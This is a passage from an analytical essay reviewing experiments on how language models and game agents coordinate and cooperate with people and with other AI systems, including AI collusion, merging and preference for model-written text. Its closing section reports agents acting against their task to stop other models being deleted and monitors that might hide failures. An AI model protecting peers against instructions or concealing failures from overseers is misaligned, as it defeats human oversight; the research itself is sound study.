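The ability to ask, which the optimist counts on, made a large difference. When the agents could not send messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 percent and Gemma 4 31B's from 8.8 to 3.8, while their ordinary scores changed little. Gemini used more of its messages to propose joint targets and agree on timing. Reasoning also helped. At the lowest available reasoning setting, Gemini's coordination score was 9.7 percent. Results in Cat and Dog were more mixed, perhaps because its players can't discuss anything. Longer reasoning helps a system make and communicate a plan, but the system can't use it to find out what a silent partner takes a lamp to mean.

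In most of these tests, each agent's partners were copies of itself. The researchers also tried six mixed teams and compared each team's results with the average of what its members had scored in teams of copies. All six scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although five scored higher on ordinary tasks. Adding a strong model evidently did not make up for the difficulty of working with unfamiliar partners, even when the agents could send each other messages. The sample is small, and two of the six teams used the same three models in different roles.

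### Groups of people and groups of models

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared models with people in a game where each member of a group names a number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The players can't communicate or see one another's choices. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low and, in half of the games, by how much. A game ends when the group hits the target or after 15 rounds. The human results come from an experiment published in 2011, and the models played with the same targets and group sizes, from 2 to 17 players.

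The difficulty is in dividing up the correction. If the total is 30 too low and each of three players adds 30, the group overshoots by 60. In general, if n players each correct the whole error e, the new error is

e − ne = −(n − 1)e

so two players swing back and forth forever, and three double their error every round. Copies of one model that reason alike from the same feedback are especially prone to this.

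When people knew the size of the error, their groups corrected about 77 percent of it per round. Groups of models corrected 139 percent on average, so they tended to overshoot. In large groups, 19 percent of human players kept the same number for a whole game, which made the problem smaller by leaving fewer players to adjust. No model did this. Human groups improved over successive games, while most groups of models showed no clear improvement.

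The scores were closer than these differences suggest. When small groups knew the size of the error, people needed 4.3 rounds on average and the models needed between 5.0 and 13.8. But when they learned only "too high" or "too low", every set of models was faster than people, who needed 9.3 rounds. In medium-sized groups, DeepSeek-V3 with step-by-step reasoning beat people under both kinds of feedback.

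Training can also change how readily models switch numbers. Maini and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, for keeping its number when that was sensible. The share of rounds in which it did so rose from near zero to almost 100 percent, but groups with a share between those extremes often solved the most games. The study's other models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, are old, so the particular errors observed may no longer be typical.

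### The missing human partner

None of these four studies put a person and a language model in the same game. The group-guessing study compared separate groups of people and models. The human players in ALEM were three of its authors, who played one session on the hardest setting without AI teammates and scored 18.9 percent on coordination. A limited search found no test of late-2026 language models with live human partners. The nearest case is the pedestrian-and-vehicle experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which people played with small, fast programs that imitated a language model. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports good results with human partners, but for a method of training game-playing agents.

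*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether rankings based on artificial partners hold up with real people. It describes a planned test of this in which 100 participants will each play alone and with four kinds of agent.

Scores between models could understate or overstate how well a model would coordinate with people. People adapt to an awkward partner, as they did in *Overcooked*, and a person who sees a lamp come on for no clear reason might ask what it means if the setting allows it. A model that has learned from human writing may also share more conventions with a person than with another developer's model. But copies of one model share habits that a person lacks, so the good results in the ten-round game and in ALEM may not carry over to human partners.

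## Does a failure to coordinate predict a failure to cooperate?

Results from shared-reward games invite a pessimistic inference. If AI agents coordinate poorly with people even when both want the same outcome, it seems naive to expect better once their interests diverge. A self-play agent in *Overcooked* blocks a person's path even though this loses it points. An agent with goals of its own would lose less by doing so and might even gain.

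An agent can be good at coordinating and bad at cooperating, or the reverse, even though cooperation usually takes some coordination. Two small games show this. The first is a pure coordination game in which two drivers each pick a side of the road. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, followed by the partner's.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
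| Keep right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, these are the payoffs that Akata and colleagues used in their tests of language models.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Defect | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

An agent that predicts its partner perfectly and cares only about its own payoff always matches its partner's side of the road and gets 1. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same agent always defects, because defecting gets it 10 instead of 8 if its partner cooperates and 5 instead of 0 if its partner defects. An agent that always cooperates in the dilemma out of goodwill still matches only half the time on the road if it has no idea which side its partner will pick.

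### What shared rewards cannot measure

Suppose an agent gives its partner's payoff some weight α, so that it maximizes

uᵢ + αuⱼ

where uᵢ is its own payoff and uⱼ is the partner's. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 1 it values both payoffs equally. In a common-payoff game the two payoffs are the same number u, so the agent maximizes (1 + α)u, and the best action is the same for every α above −1. A selfish agent and a generous one with equal skill will therefore play identically and make the same mistakes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, α matters at once. Against a partner who is sure to cooperate, cooperating is worth 8 + 8α and defecting is worth 10, so the agent cooperates only if α is above 0.25.

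An agent's score with human partners in *Overcooked* or *Hanabi*, whether low or high, is therefore no evidence of whether it is motivated to cooperate. A developer whose agent scores well learns nothing about what it would do if it could gain at people's expense.

Many of the failures also had simple fixes, such as training with weaker partners in *Overcooked* or adding a small bonus for sharing information in Yadav and colleagues' experiment. However, practice with weaker partners helped because the reward already favoured good teamwork. If an agent's interests diverge from people's, knowing them better may just make it better at exploiting them.

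Unlike a self-play agent, an agent with interests of its own may also have a reason to learn human conventions. If people control something it wants, such as money, electricity or permission to keep running, understanding them helps it get that. This incentive acts like a larger share of human partners in the model of competing conventions. A merchant learns a foreign language to sell to foreigners, whether or not he likes them, and a swindler learns it to cheat them. The incentive therefore makes coordination more likely, but whether people benefit depends partly on what they can do when someone cheats them.

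### An algorithm that bargains with people

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, tested this kind of situation before large language models existed. They compared 25 algorithms in repeated two-player games, most of which mix common and conflicting interests. The best all-round performer, S++, chooses among several strategies. Some of these offer the partner a deal and punish a partner who breaks it. S++ has an aspiration level A, roughly the payoff per round it thinks it can get, and considers only strategies that might reach it. After following one for m rounds with an average payoff of R, it updates the level to

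A ← λᵐA + (1 − λᵐ)R

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If the results are disappointing, A falls and more strategies qualify.

This procedure gives no weight to the partner's payoff. In Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down but both do badly if neither does, S++ first tries to bully a copy of itself, then moves to fair cooperation when the bullying fails. Against one weaker learning algorithm, it quickly learned to bully and kept doing so. S++ cooperates with partners it can't exploit, so its cooperation offers people some reassurance only as long as it can't exploit them.

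S++ cooperated well with copies of itself, but with people it reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30 percent of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently in these games either, so the low rate may not be an example of the familiar failure of self-play agents.

Crandall and colleagues then let the players exchange messages from a fixed list before each round. The new version of the algorithm, S#, announces the plan of its current strategy and takes the partner's proposals into account when choosing one. In the final study, 66 people played three games without knowing whether their partner was human. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants couldn't tell whether their partner was a person or S#, even though S# made more threats and people gave more praise.

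The messages were free and non-binding, so they didn't change the payoffs. They could only change what each player expected the other to do. Much of the original failure to cooperate was therefore probably a failure to coordinate on one of several possible deals, so the pessimistic inference is partly right.

Two copies of S# that could exchange messages cooperated more reliably than any pair that included a person. Without messages, two copies still did about as well as people who had them. Crandall and colleagues attribute the difference to two human habits. Many people abandoned cooperation after it was established, which nearly always lowered their own payoff, and a sizable share broke promises. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* revisits the gap between machine and human partners and looks for machine behaviour that gets people to cooperate without words.

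### Language models with something to gain

In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma games that Akata and colleagues ran, GPT-4 scored well largely by defecting. After its partner defected once, it never cooperated again. When the researchers told it that the partner would defect once and then cooperate from then on, it defected in all ten rounds. Defecting in every round is the standard game-theoretic strategy for selfish players who know when the game will end. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so selfish players defect then. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. However, GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

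Selfishness can't explain GPT-4's play in the Battle of the Sexes. In this game, two players choose between football and ballet. Meeting at football gives one player 10 and the other 7, meeting at ballet reverses this, and going to different places gives both 0. People often take turns, which earns each of them an average of 8.5 per round. When GPT-4 was paired with a simple program that took turns, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. They met in half the rounds, so GPT-4 averaged 5. If GPT-4 had taken turns too, both players would have earned more.

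When asked to predict its partner's next move, GPT-4 correctly predicted the alternation from round 5, and from round 3 when it only watched the game. In the 2023 version of the study by Akata and colleagues, it started to take turns in round 6 once the prompt made it predict the partner's move before choosing its own. When the researchers later tried this prompt with human partners, it led to more successful coordination and more joint cooperation, and participants more often believed that they were playing with a person.

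GPT-4 is now an old model, and other experiments have found different levels of cooperation. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports that three language models tended to cooperate more than people do in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without explicit reasoning across six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and did less to enforce norms, and groups with more of them earned less in total when games were repeated.

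This is close to a finding that more intelligent systems defect more, which *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* says would change its author's mind. It falls short because a model that reasons at length isn't necessarily more intelligent in the essay's sense. But it is more relevant to the hope of automatic cooperation than any *Overcooked* score, since these games, unlike *Overcooked*, reward selfishness.

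A more basic limitation of all these tests is that the points exist only in the prompt, and the language model may have no stake in them. The experiments show how a model plays a character with something to gain, and small changes in wording can change that character. These results leave open whether future systems will have lasting interests of their own, and what those interests would be.

Cooperation also depends on people's motives. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants knew whether their partner was a person or a machine. They cooperated with "fair" language-model agents about as often as with other people, but less often with selfish agents. They also cooperated less with agents designed to be cooperative, even though those agents almost always cooperated. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023),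 an online experiment with 1,198 people, participants reciprocated more with a machine when they knew that a human would receive its earnings.

### Competition between misaligned advisers

Users might benefit from AI systems whose goals differ from their own if those systems have to compete for their attention. The convex-hull theorem of Collina and colleagues shows that users can benefit in this way when some weighted average of the systems' goals is close to the user's.

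Suppose 40 percent of patients need drug 1 and the other 60 percent need drug 2. The doctor's payoff is 10 for a correct prescription and 0 for a wrong one. Two drug companies each offer her a model that can identify the right drug. Each model's payoff is the same as hers, plus 12 whenever she prescribes its own company's drug. Each model therefore gets a higher payoff when she prescribes its company's drug, even if that drug is the wrong one. Yet the average of the two models' payoffs is always the doctor's payoff plus 6, so her goal lies exactly in the convex hull of theirs.

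If the first company's model were the only one, its best policy would be to recommend drug 1 whenever drug 1 was right and in two-thirds of the cases where it was wrong. Its recommendations of drug 1 would then be correct half the time, just often enough for the doctor to follow them. She would prescribe correctly in 60 percent of cases, the same as if she had no advice and always chose drug 2. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies situations like this, with one misaligned adviser and no competitor.

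With both models available, the deception fails. The two bonuses add up to 12 whatever the doctor prescribes, but each wrong prescription lowers the models' combined payoff by 20. If she makes any mistakes, at least one model is getting less than it would if she knew the truth. Either model can tell her the truth on its own, so a model that would gain from doing so will. In equilibrium she always prescribes correctly, although neither company's goals fully match hers.

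The user has a powerful role in this theory. Each provider commits in advance to a rule for how its model will answer. In the main version, the user knows these rules, questions every model privately and draws the right conclusions. In one variant, she need only choose an approximately best action. In another, she tests all the models and then uses only the best one. In every version, she takes the final action, and the models' preferences depend only on that action and the state of the world. The theory does not cover AI systems that can achieve their goals without relying on her to act.

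The convex-hull condition also fails if the models share an interest that the user lacks. Suppose some patients need no drug at all. Both companies still earn 12 from a sale and nothing from sending the patient home. Every weighted average of their goals therefore favours prescribing a drug, and competition over which drug to sell won't remove that bias.

Collina and colleagues tested how easily the condition holds. They wrote a prompt to represent a person's ethical views, had a language model rephrase it 100 times and compared the judgements each version gave on 1,000 scenarios. A weighted combination of the rephrased versions matched the original much better than any single version did. They found something similar with real people's answers to opinion surveys. The first test is rather favourable to the theory, because rephrasing tends to produce scattered errors that cancel out. Companies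 that train on similar data and sell similar products may instead share their errors. In Collina and colleagues' simulations, competition reliably helped the user when the condition held, but not always when it failed.

### Who can afford to ignore whom?

Beren Millidge, who gave the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* in December 2025, expects competition to favour cooperation for a more general reason. A system stronger than any other is still weaker than all the others together, and they can unite against it. Millidge suggests that if most AI systems are reasonably well aligned, they will have good reason to unite against one that isn't.

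The Prisoner's Dilemma can show how much this depends on the balance of power. Suppose an AI system and a person play it repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ of another. The person cooperates until the system defects and then stops for good, after which the system gets d in every later round. If it always cooperates, its expected total is 8/(1 − δ). If it defects at once, it gets 10 + δd/(1 − δ). A selfish system therefore does at least as well by cooperating when

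δ ≥ 2/(10 − d)

Repeated play protects people only while an AI system would be worse off without their cooperation. With the usual payoff for mutual defection, d = 5, a 40 percent chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation. If the system has other ways to get what the person provided, d rises. At d = 7 the chance has to be at least 67 percent, and once d reaches 8 no chance of another round, however high, is enough.

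Species of unequal power can coexist and even cooperate, which is somewhat reassuring. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the monkeys in turn help the wolves find rodents. People could wipe out bees but benefit from keeping them alive. We mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Destroying a rival often takes more effort than working with it or avoiding it. Greater capability makes all of these options easier, so it doesn't by itself favour destruction.

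But these examples include only species that still exist. People have wiped out other species without hostility, by clearing the forests they lived in. Bees are also safe with us because they are useful, not powerful, and human labour may not stay useful to AI systems forever. Commenters on Millidge's talk similarly argued that cooperation may well evolve among AI systems without including people, and one pointed out that humans' treatment of less powerful species is not encouraging.

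### Selection for selfish systems

Natural selection can also give a much darker picture of competition. It requires only that designs differ, compete and get copied at different rates, so it can act on software as well as on animals. If one company's AI system never breaks the law and a rival's breaks it whenever it can avoid getting caught, the rival's system has more options, and its design may spread over many rounds of copying. A system can be selfish in this sense without selfish intentions, just as a lion that kills another male's cubs need not intend to spread its genes. Even if careful developers build systems that care about people, less scrupulous systems could displace them.

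This argument is compatible with Millidge's. Selection can favour both cooperation within a group and indifference to everyone outside it, as it often has in humans. Whether people count as insiders depends on what they can offer or withhold.

Companies and their customers currently do much of the selecting among AI models, so a model spreads by being useful to them, a bit like a dog breed. Their choices give selection a direction it lacked among wild animals. That direction isn't always good, since customers reward a model for seeming helpful and may not notice when it isn't. If companies hand more of these decisions to AI systems, for instance to save money, the pressure to please people weakens.

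### How misunderstandings weaken a motive

All of these arguments concern what an AI system stands to gain from people, and none relies on agents being bad at *Hanabi*. But coordination affects that gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose that a person and an AI system both try to cooperate but sometimes misread each other, and that both get nothing when this happens. If they misread each other in more than 37.5 percent of rounds, the system averages less than the 5 it would get from mutual defection. If it can get 7 elsewhere, perhaps by working with other AI systems that it understands better, the limit drops to 12.5 percent. Misunderstandings alone could therefore remove a selfish system's reason to cooperate with people.

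People's relations with ants are an extreme case. Ants could do useful work in spaces too small for us in exchange for sugar. Katja Grace's 2023 essay *We Don't Trade With Ants* argues that we don't make such trades mainly because we can't talk to ants, and that AI systems would not have this problem with us. Language models support part of this point, since they can discuss a plan with a person, which the *Overcooked* agents could not.

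The coordination experiments give some reason to doubt that cooperation will happen automatically, because even a willing AI system may misread people so often that they don't want to work with it. The experiments can't show that AI systems lack a motive to cooperate, because every agent in a common-payoff game has the same incentive to help its partner. To detect a missing motive, researchers would have to keep the task and its conventions the same, let the agent gain by making the person worse off, and see whether the person's score falls.

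## Do AI systems coordinate with each other in ways that leave people out?

An AI system that works more smoothly with other AI systems than with people has a reason to deal mainly with other AI systems, even if it is not hostile to people. If many systems did this, they would leave people out.

Critch warned of this in a 2020 overview of how much different areas of AI research might help prevent a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. He gave research on training several agents together only 2 points out of 10, because he expected it mostly to help companies deploy fleets of machines that interact very fast. He saw the most promise in this area in work on cooperation between separately trained agents in competitive settings, since it might prevent conflicts that cause people collateral damage. But he thought even this work could make it easier for machines to "cooperate and/or collude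 at the exclusion of humans". People might then gradually lose their say, and machines that cooperate better and faster might eventually replace them.

This warning applies to much of the research on zero-shot coordination. Other-play improved scores with human partners as well as between AI agents, but a method tested only between AI agents could help AI systems coordinate with each other without helping them coordinate with people.

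An older version of the worry concerns AI systems that merge. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compared two AI systems that want to cooperate with two companies that want to do the same. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but find it harder to make sure that everyone in the larger company serves its owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AI systems than for companies.

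Dai's later post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* describes merging as a combination of utility functions, which are formal statements of how much a system values each outcome. In the simplest case, two systems with utilities U₁ and U₂ would become one system that maximizes

wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

where the weight w, between 0 and 1, depends on how strong each side's bargaining position is. People who aren't party to the deal have no term in this formula.

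The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines, much as retired people do in a law-abiding country, provided that the machines used the same law among themselves as with people. Dai concludes that if AI systems can keep the peace by merging, they don't need such a law, and people lose the protection of sharing it. Dai adds that an AI system that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't, so being controllable by people would make it a worse partner for other AI systems.

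### Would AI systems really coordinate so easily?

There are good reasons to doubt these predictions. Today's language models don't contain an explicit formula for their goals, so it is unclear what merging two of them would involve. Reading each other's code may not help AI systems trust each other as much as some people expect, because a neural network's code consists mostly of numbers that nobody can interpret well. Those numbers may reveal little more about whether a system will keep an agreement than a brain scan reveals about whether a person will keep a promise. An AI system could instead run a copy of its partner to see how it behaves, but the copy might detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

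Similar training might also give AI systems similar goals, but that wouldn't necessarily make them cooperate. People are very similar to one another and still fight. Two copies of a selfish person would compete for the same house, because each would want it for themselves.

One reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would see what it could gain from coordination and find a way around the obstacles. For example, two systems without utility functions could jointly build a successor whose aims are a compromise between theirs. This is possible, but it assumes abilities that current systems don't have. If those abilities grow gradually, early signs should appear in experiments with current models.

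Poor coordination among AI systems wouldn't guarantee people's safety either. The Spanish conquerors of the Americas fought one another while they were conquering the people who lived there.

Experiments with language models bear on three ways AI systems could leave people out. Models may match one another's choices better than they match people's, favour AI partners and AI-made work, or act together against their instructions.

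### Models match one another more often than people do

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people in the United States and 16 language models to name things like a city, a flower or a month in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. Some only had to give a valid answer, others had to give the same answer as a partner, and the rest had to give a different one. People partnered with other people, and models with other models. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer, averaged over 12 topics.

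| Partners | Any valid answer | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Even two different models matched far more often than two people did. In the pet game, Hayler and colleagues found that different models kept misreading each other's signals, but a lamp has no natural connection to cats or dogs. Models share a lot of background knowledge about cities and flowers, so some cities and flowers stand out. The models' lead over people also depends on the questions. Aharon and colleagues found no such lead on multiple-choice questions when people were trying to match.

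Agreement among models leaves people out only if people give different answers. Ballestero and colleagues did not pair people with models, but they list each group's most common answers. When the aim was to match, people and models had the same most common answer in only 4 of the 12 topics (blue, rose, pizza and honesty). Asked for a car manufacturer, 47 percent of people said Ford, while the models said Toyota 98 percent of the time. Asked for a month, people most often said November, probably because they took part on 24 November, and the models most often said January.

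These lists allow a rough estimate of how often a person and a model would match. For each answer, one multiplies the share of people who gave it by the share of model responses that gave it, and then adds up the products. For car manufacturers this gives

0.47 × 0.021 + 0.23 × 0.978 + 0.13 × 0.001 ≈ 0.23

where the three terms stand for Ford, Toyota and Honda. The average over all 12 topics is about 30 percent. The estimate leaves out rare answers, and each group was trying to match its own kind, so the true figure for mixed pairs could be somewhat different.

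If this is roughly right, people match a model about as often as they match another person, but models match each other much more often than they match people. When success depends on matching and everyone can choose their partners, AI systems would then have a reason to choose one another, while people would have no reason to prefer either kind of partner.

Knowing a little about people would close much of this gap. A model that always gave the most popular human answer would match a person about 49 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for two people. In one version, Ballestero and colleagues told the models that their partner was "another person". The models' written reasoning then mentioned a human partner more often, but copies of a model agreed with one another about as often as before. That agreement rate doesn't show whether their answers moved closer to people's.

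The zero-shot argument predicts that AI systems will settle on choices that people need not share, and the favourites of people and models did differ on 8 of the 12 topics. But it gives no reason to expect separately trained systems to agree with one another. In the lever game, agents from separate runs matched only one time in nine. Language models match more often, probably because their developers train them on similar data and build them in similar ways. Much of that data is human writing, which presumably also explains why people and models agree as often as they do.

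### When sameness shuts people out

Similar models can harm people even when nobody is trying to coordinate. Suppose five employers each use software that wrongly rejects 20 percent of good applicants. If the programs make their mistakes independently, only about 0.03 percent of good applicants are wrongly rejected by all five (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If all five employers use the same model and it makes the same mistakes every time, 20 percent are.

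The results for partners who had to differ suggest that this is a weakness. A model that always gives the same reply to the same message can never differ from its copy. Real models vary their answers somewhat, but copies still gave the same answer 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people. When Ballestero and colleagues had the models write a long list of valid answers and pick one at random, that fell to 12 percent. The models evidently had enough answers available but didn't make good use of them by default.

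Different models collided less often than copies, so a market with several independent models gives people some protection. That protection is limited, because the 9 percent rate for different models is still more than twice the human rate. The zero-shot argument concerns agents that fail to match when they should, so it barely applies here.

### Conventions in groups of models

The naming experiments lasted one move. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied repeated interactions between models. The researchers put 24 copies of a model in a group and repeatedly drew two at random. Each picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could remember its last five games but did not know it belonged to a group.

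With three of the four models, the whole group was using a single letter by about round 15. Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. Nobody had proposed a letter or rewarded the group for agreeing, so these were conventions in Lewis's sense, or close to it.

In a version with only Q and M, groups settled on M much more often than on Q, even though agents with no memory of earlier games chose the two about equally often. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents react to their first few games. One model almost always kept a letter that had just worked and switched after a failure. After two failures, however, it leaned towards M more strongly than it leaned towards Q when the letters were swapped. By the third game, it was choosing M 56 percent of the time. More agents then met partners who played M, which made M more successful still.

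A developer who tested one such agent on its own would therefore have found no preference. Tests of single systems might also miss it if a group of AI systems drifted away from a convention that people use.

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding committed agents, which always used the other letter. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. The 2 percent result came from groups of 48, so one committed agent was enough. Groups of another model abandoned their weaker convention without any committed agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 percent.

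These thresholds matter for the earlier model of competing conventions, in which an AI system switches to the human convention H once slightly more than half of its partners use it. That model assumes the system calculates which convention works best, but groups of language models apparently don't switch so predictably. A few people who kept to H might be enough to switch a whole group of AI systems, or even a clear majority might not be. People also tend to adapt to awkward partners, as they did in *Overcooked*, and a minority that gives way has much less influence. Someone who wanted AI systems to adopt a harmful convention could also try to do it with a small, persistent minority.

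Each group consisted of copies of a single model, and no people took part. The newest model used dates from 2024. The conventions were also easy to join, since anyone who watched a few rounds could have played M. Conventions like these would exclude people only if they were hard to notice or learn, perhaps because there were thousands of them or because the systems exchanged messages too quickly for anyone to follow.

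### A shared taste for model-written text

AI systems could also leave people out by preferring what other AI systems produce. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI AI Bias* with a method economists use to study hiring discrimination. They showed language models two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which product to buy. Since the product was the same, the choice should have depended on little except the writing.

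The models usually picked the product with the model-written description. In the final version of the study, five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time. People who didn't know who had written the descriptions chose GPT-4's only 36 percent of the time. If GPT-4 simply wrote better advertisements, people should have preferred its descriptions too.

The evidence of discrimination is weaker for summaries of scientific papers. In the 2024 version of the study, people also favoured GPT-4's summaries, choosing them 60 percent of the time, so the models may have been responding to better writing. Laurito and colleagues therefore claim to have found discrimination for products but not for papers. The human judges were a small group of research assistants, not shoppers.

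The models penalised human prose, so a seller can avoid the penalty by having a model write the advertisement. Laurito and colleagues compare the cost of this to a tax on taking part in the market. They also describe a worse possibility, in which AI agents trade on their own account and people have no access to the best models, so they could not overcome the disadvantage by paying for one.

Whether each model prefers its own writing is a separate matter. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the final data, in which each of five models judged text by all five. He describes the share of cases in which model j chose text by model i over the human text as

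yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, aᵢ measures how attractive model i's writing is to all the models, bⱼ measures how much model j favours model-written text in general, and eᵢⱼ is noise. γ applies only when a model judges its own writing. Because every model judged every other, γ is the average for models judging their own text minus the average for models judging one another's.

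For products, the two averages were 78.8 and 77.5 percent, so the models favoured their own text by 1.3 percentage points. Across products, papers and film summaries together, the difference was 1.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.14). Żatuchin calculates that the study would have detected a 5-point preference 97 percent of the time. A preference below 5 points could exist, but it would be far smaller than the gap of at least 41 points between models and people on GPT-4's product descriptions. All five models came out in 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he acknowledges that the answer matters to his business.

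A shared taste among models helps people who use AI, since text polished by one model would probably score well with the others too. But it also means that someone who writes without AI can't escape the disadvantage by finding a buyer who uses a different model.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) examined whether models that assess job applicants favour text that resembles their own. According to the University of Maryland (2026), their findings suggest that models may systematically prefer résumés written by the same model. Żatuchin writes that such results vary from model to model, and that other studies found models favouring text by closely related models. If employers' models do prefer their own writing, applicants who use a different model or none are at a disadvantage.

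The zero-shot argument gives only weak grounds to expect any of this, because a buyer choosing between two advertisements has no partner whose action it must match. The two cases are loosely similar in that a self-play agent does best with a familiar kind of partner, and a language model may favour a familiar kind of prose. Żatuchin cites research in which models gave higher marks to text that was more predictable to them, whoever had written it. But a bias towards familiar prose could exist even if AI systems coordinated perfectly with people.

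### Cooperation with a similar partner

AI systems may also cooperate more easily with partners that think as they do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With no information about the partner, eight of the models defected almost every time, and GPT-4o chose roughly at random. The researchers then told the models how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent.

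Six models defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, each reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent similarity, in 70 percent of its games, then went back to defecting as similarity rose further.

A selfish player can have a reason to cooperate here if it takes its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose. Take the payoffs from the earlier example, where mutual cooperation pays each player 8, mutual defection pays 5, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players intend to defect, and one believes that if it changed its mind, its partner would do the same with probability b. By switching to cooperation, it expects

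8b + 0(1 − b) = 8b

and by defecting it gets 5. Cooperation is therefore better when b is above 5/8, or 62.5 percent.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because choosing to cooperate is evidence that the partner will too. It is unsound under causal decision theory, because neither player's choice affects the other's, and defecting gives a player a better outcome whatever the partner does. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason in the causal way. Kundu and colleagues mention Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models were more favourable to the evidential view, so this kind of cooperation could become more common.

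The models' written reasoning points to self-interest rather than the loyalty that the study's title suggests. The models mostly discussed how to maximize their own payoff and seldom mentioned the good of both players. A model that cooperates for this reason will cooperate with any partner it expects to mirror its choice, and has no special concern for AI systems.

People might still miss out if AI systems rely on similarity when deciding whether to cooperate. There is good reason to expect two copies of a model to think alike, but usually not a person and a model, so AI systems could reach deals with one another that they wouldn't reach with a person. The person would be no worse off than if similarity had never come up, since nearly all the models defected in that case too, but would be worse off relative to the AI systems that now cooperate.

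The signal was also easy to fake. The basis for the similarity score made almost no difference, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random scores. Some models cooperated after being told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models compared their own reasoning with a partner's, they consistently judged the two to be very similar. A person or a hostile AI system might therefore obtain cooperation by claiming to think like the model. Testing whether this works for people would require an experiment with human partners.

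The connection with the zero-shot argument is again weak. Training with copies could make an agent good at predicting copies, and the similarity studies show one way such predictions might support cooperation. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the meaning of each action was already clear, so the models had no convention to learn. They only had to decide whether to give up a possible gain.

### Protecting other models

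Joint action against people's instructions would be the most serious kind of exclusion. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that AI agents sometimes acted to stop other models from being deleted, although nobody had asked them to and it conflicted with their task. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* reports that the lead author, Dawn Song, worries about companies that use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A monitor that protects the system it checks won't report that system's failures.

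Critics offer less alarming explanations. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that models learn from human data and that people tend to protect one another, so the behaviour may be imitation. Others suspect that the models recognised that the test was artificial, or think that calling odd behaviour "protection" makes it sound too human. Yujin Potter, who co-wrote the study, replied that the researchers had described an outcome and never claimed that the models had a motive to protect their peers.

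If an AI monitor hides another model's failure, the company relying on that monitor has the same problem whether the monitor's loyalty is real or imitated. A monitor might also miss the failure without trying to protect the other model, just because the two share blind spots.

Predictions about future systems depend heavily on the motive for this behaviour. If it comes from imitating people, different training data or instructions might remove it. But if future systems had lasting goals that they could pursue better together, they would have a reason to keep cooperating when developers tried to stop them. One model protecting another isn't yet cooperation of this kind, because the protected model need not do anything in return or even know about it.

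The zero-shot argument is hardly relevant to this kind of behaviour. An agent that misreads a hint in *Hanabi* is still trying to get the score its human partner wants, but a monitor that conceals a failure may fully understand its instructions.
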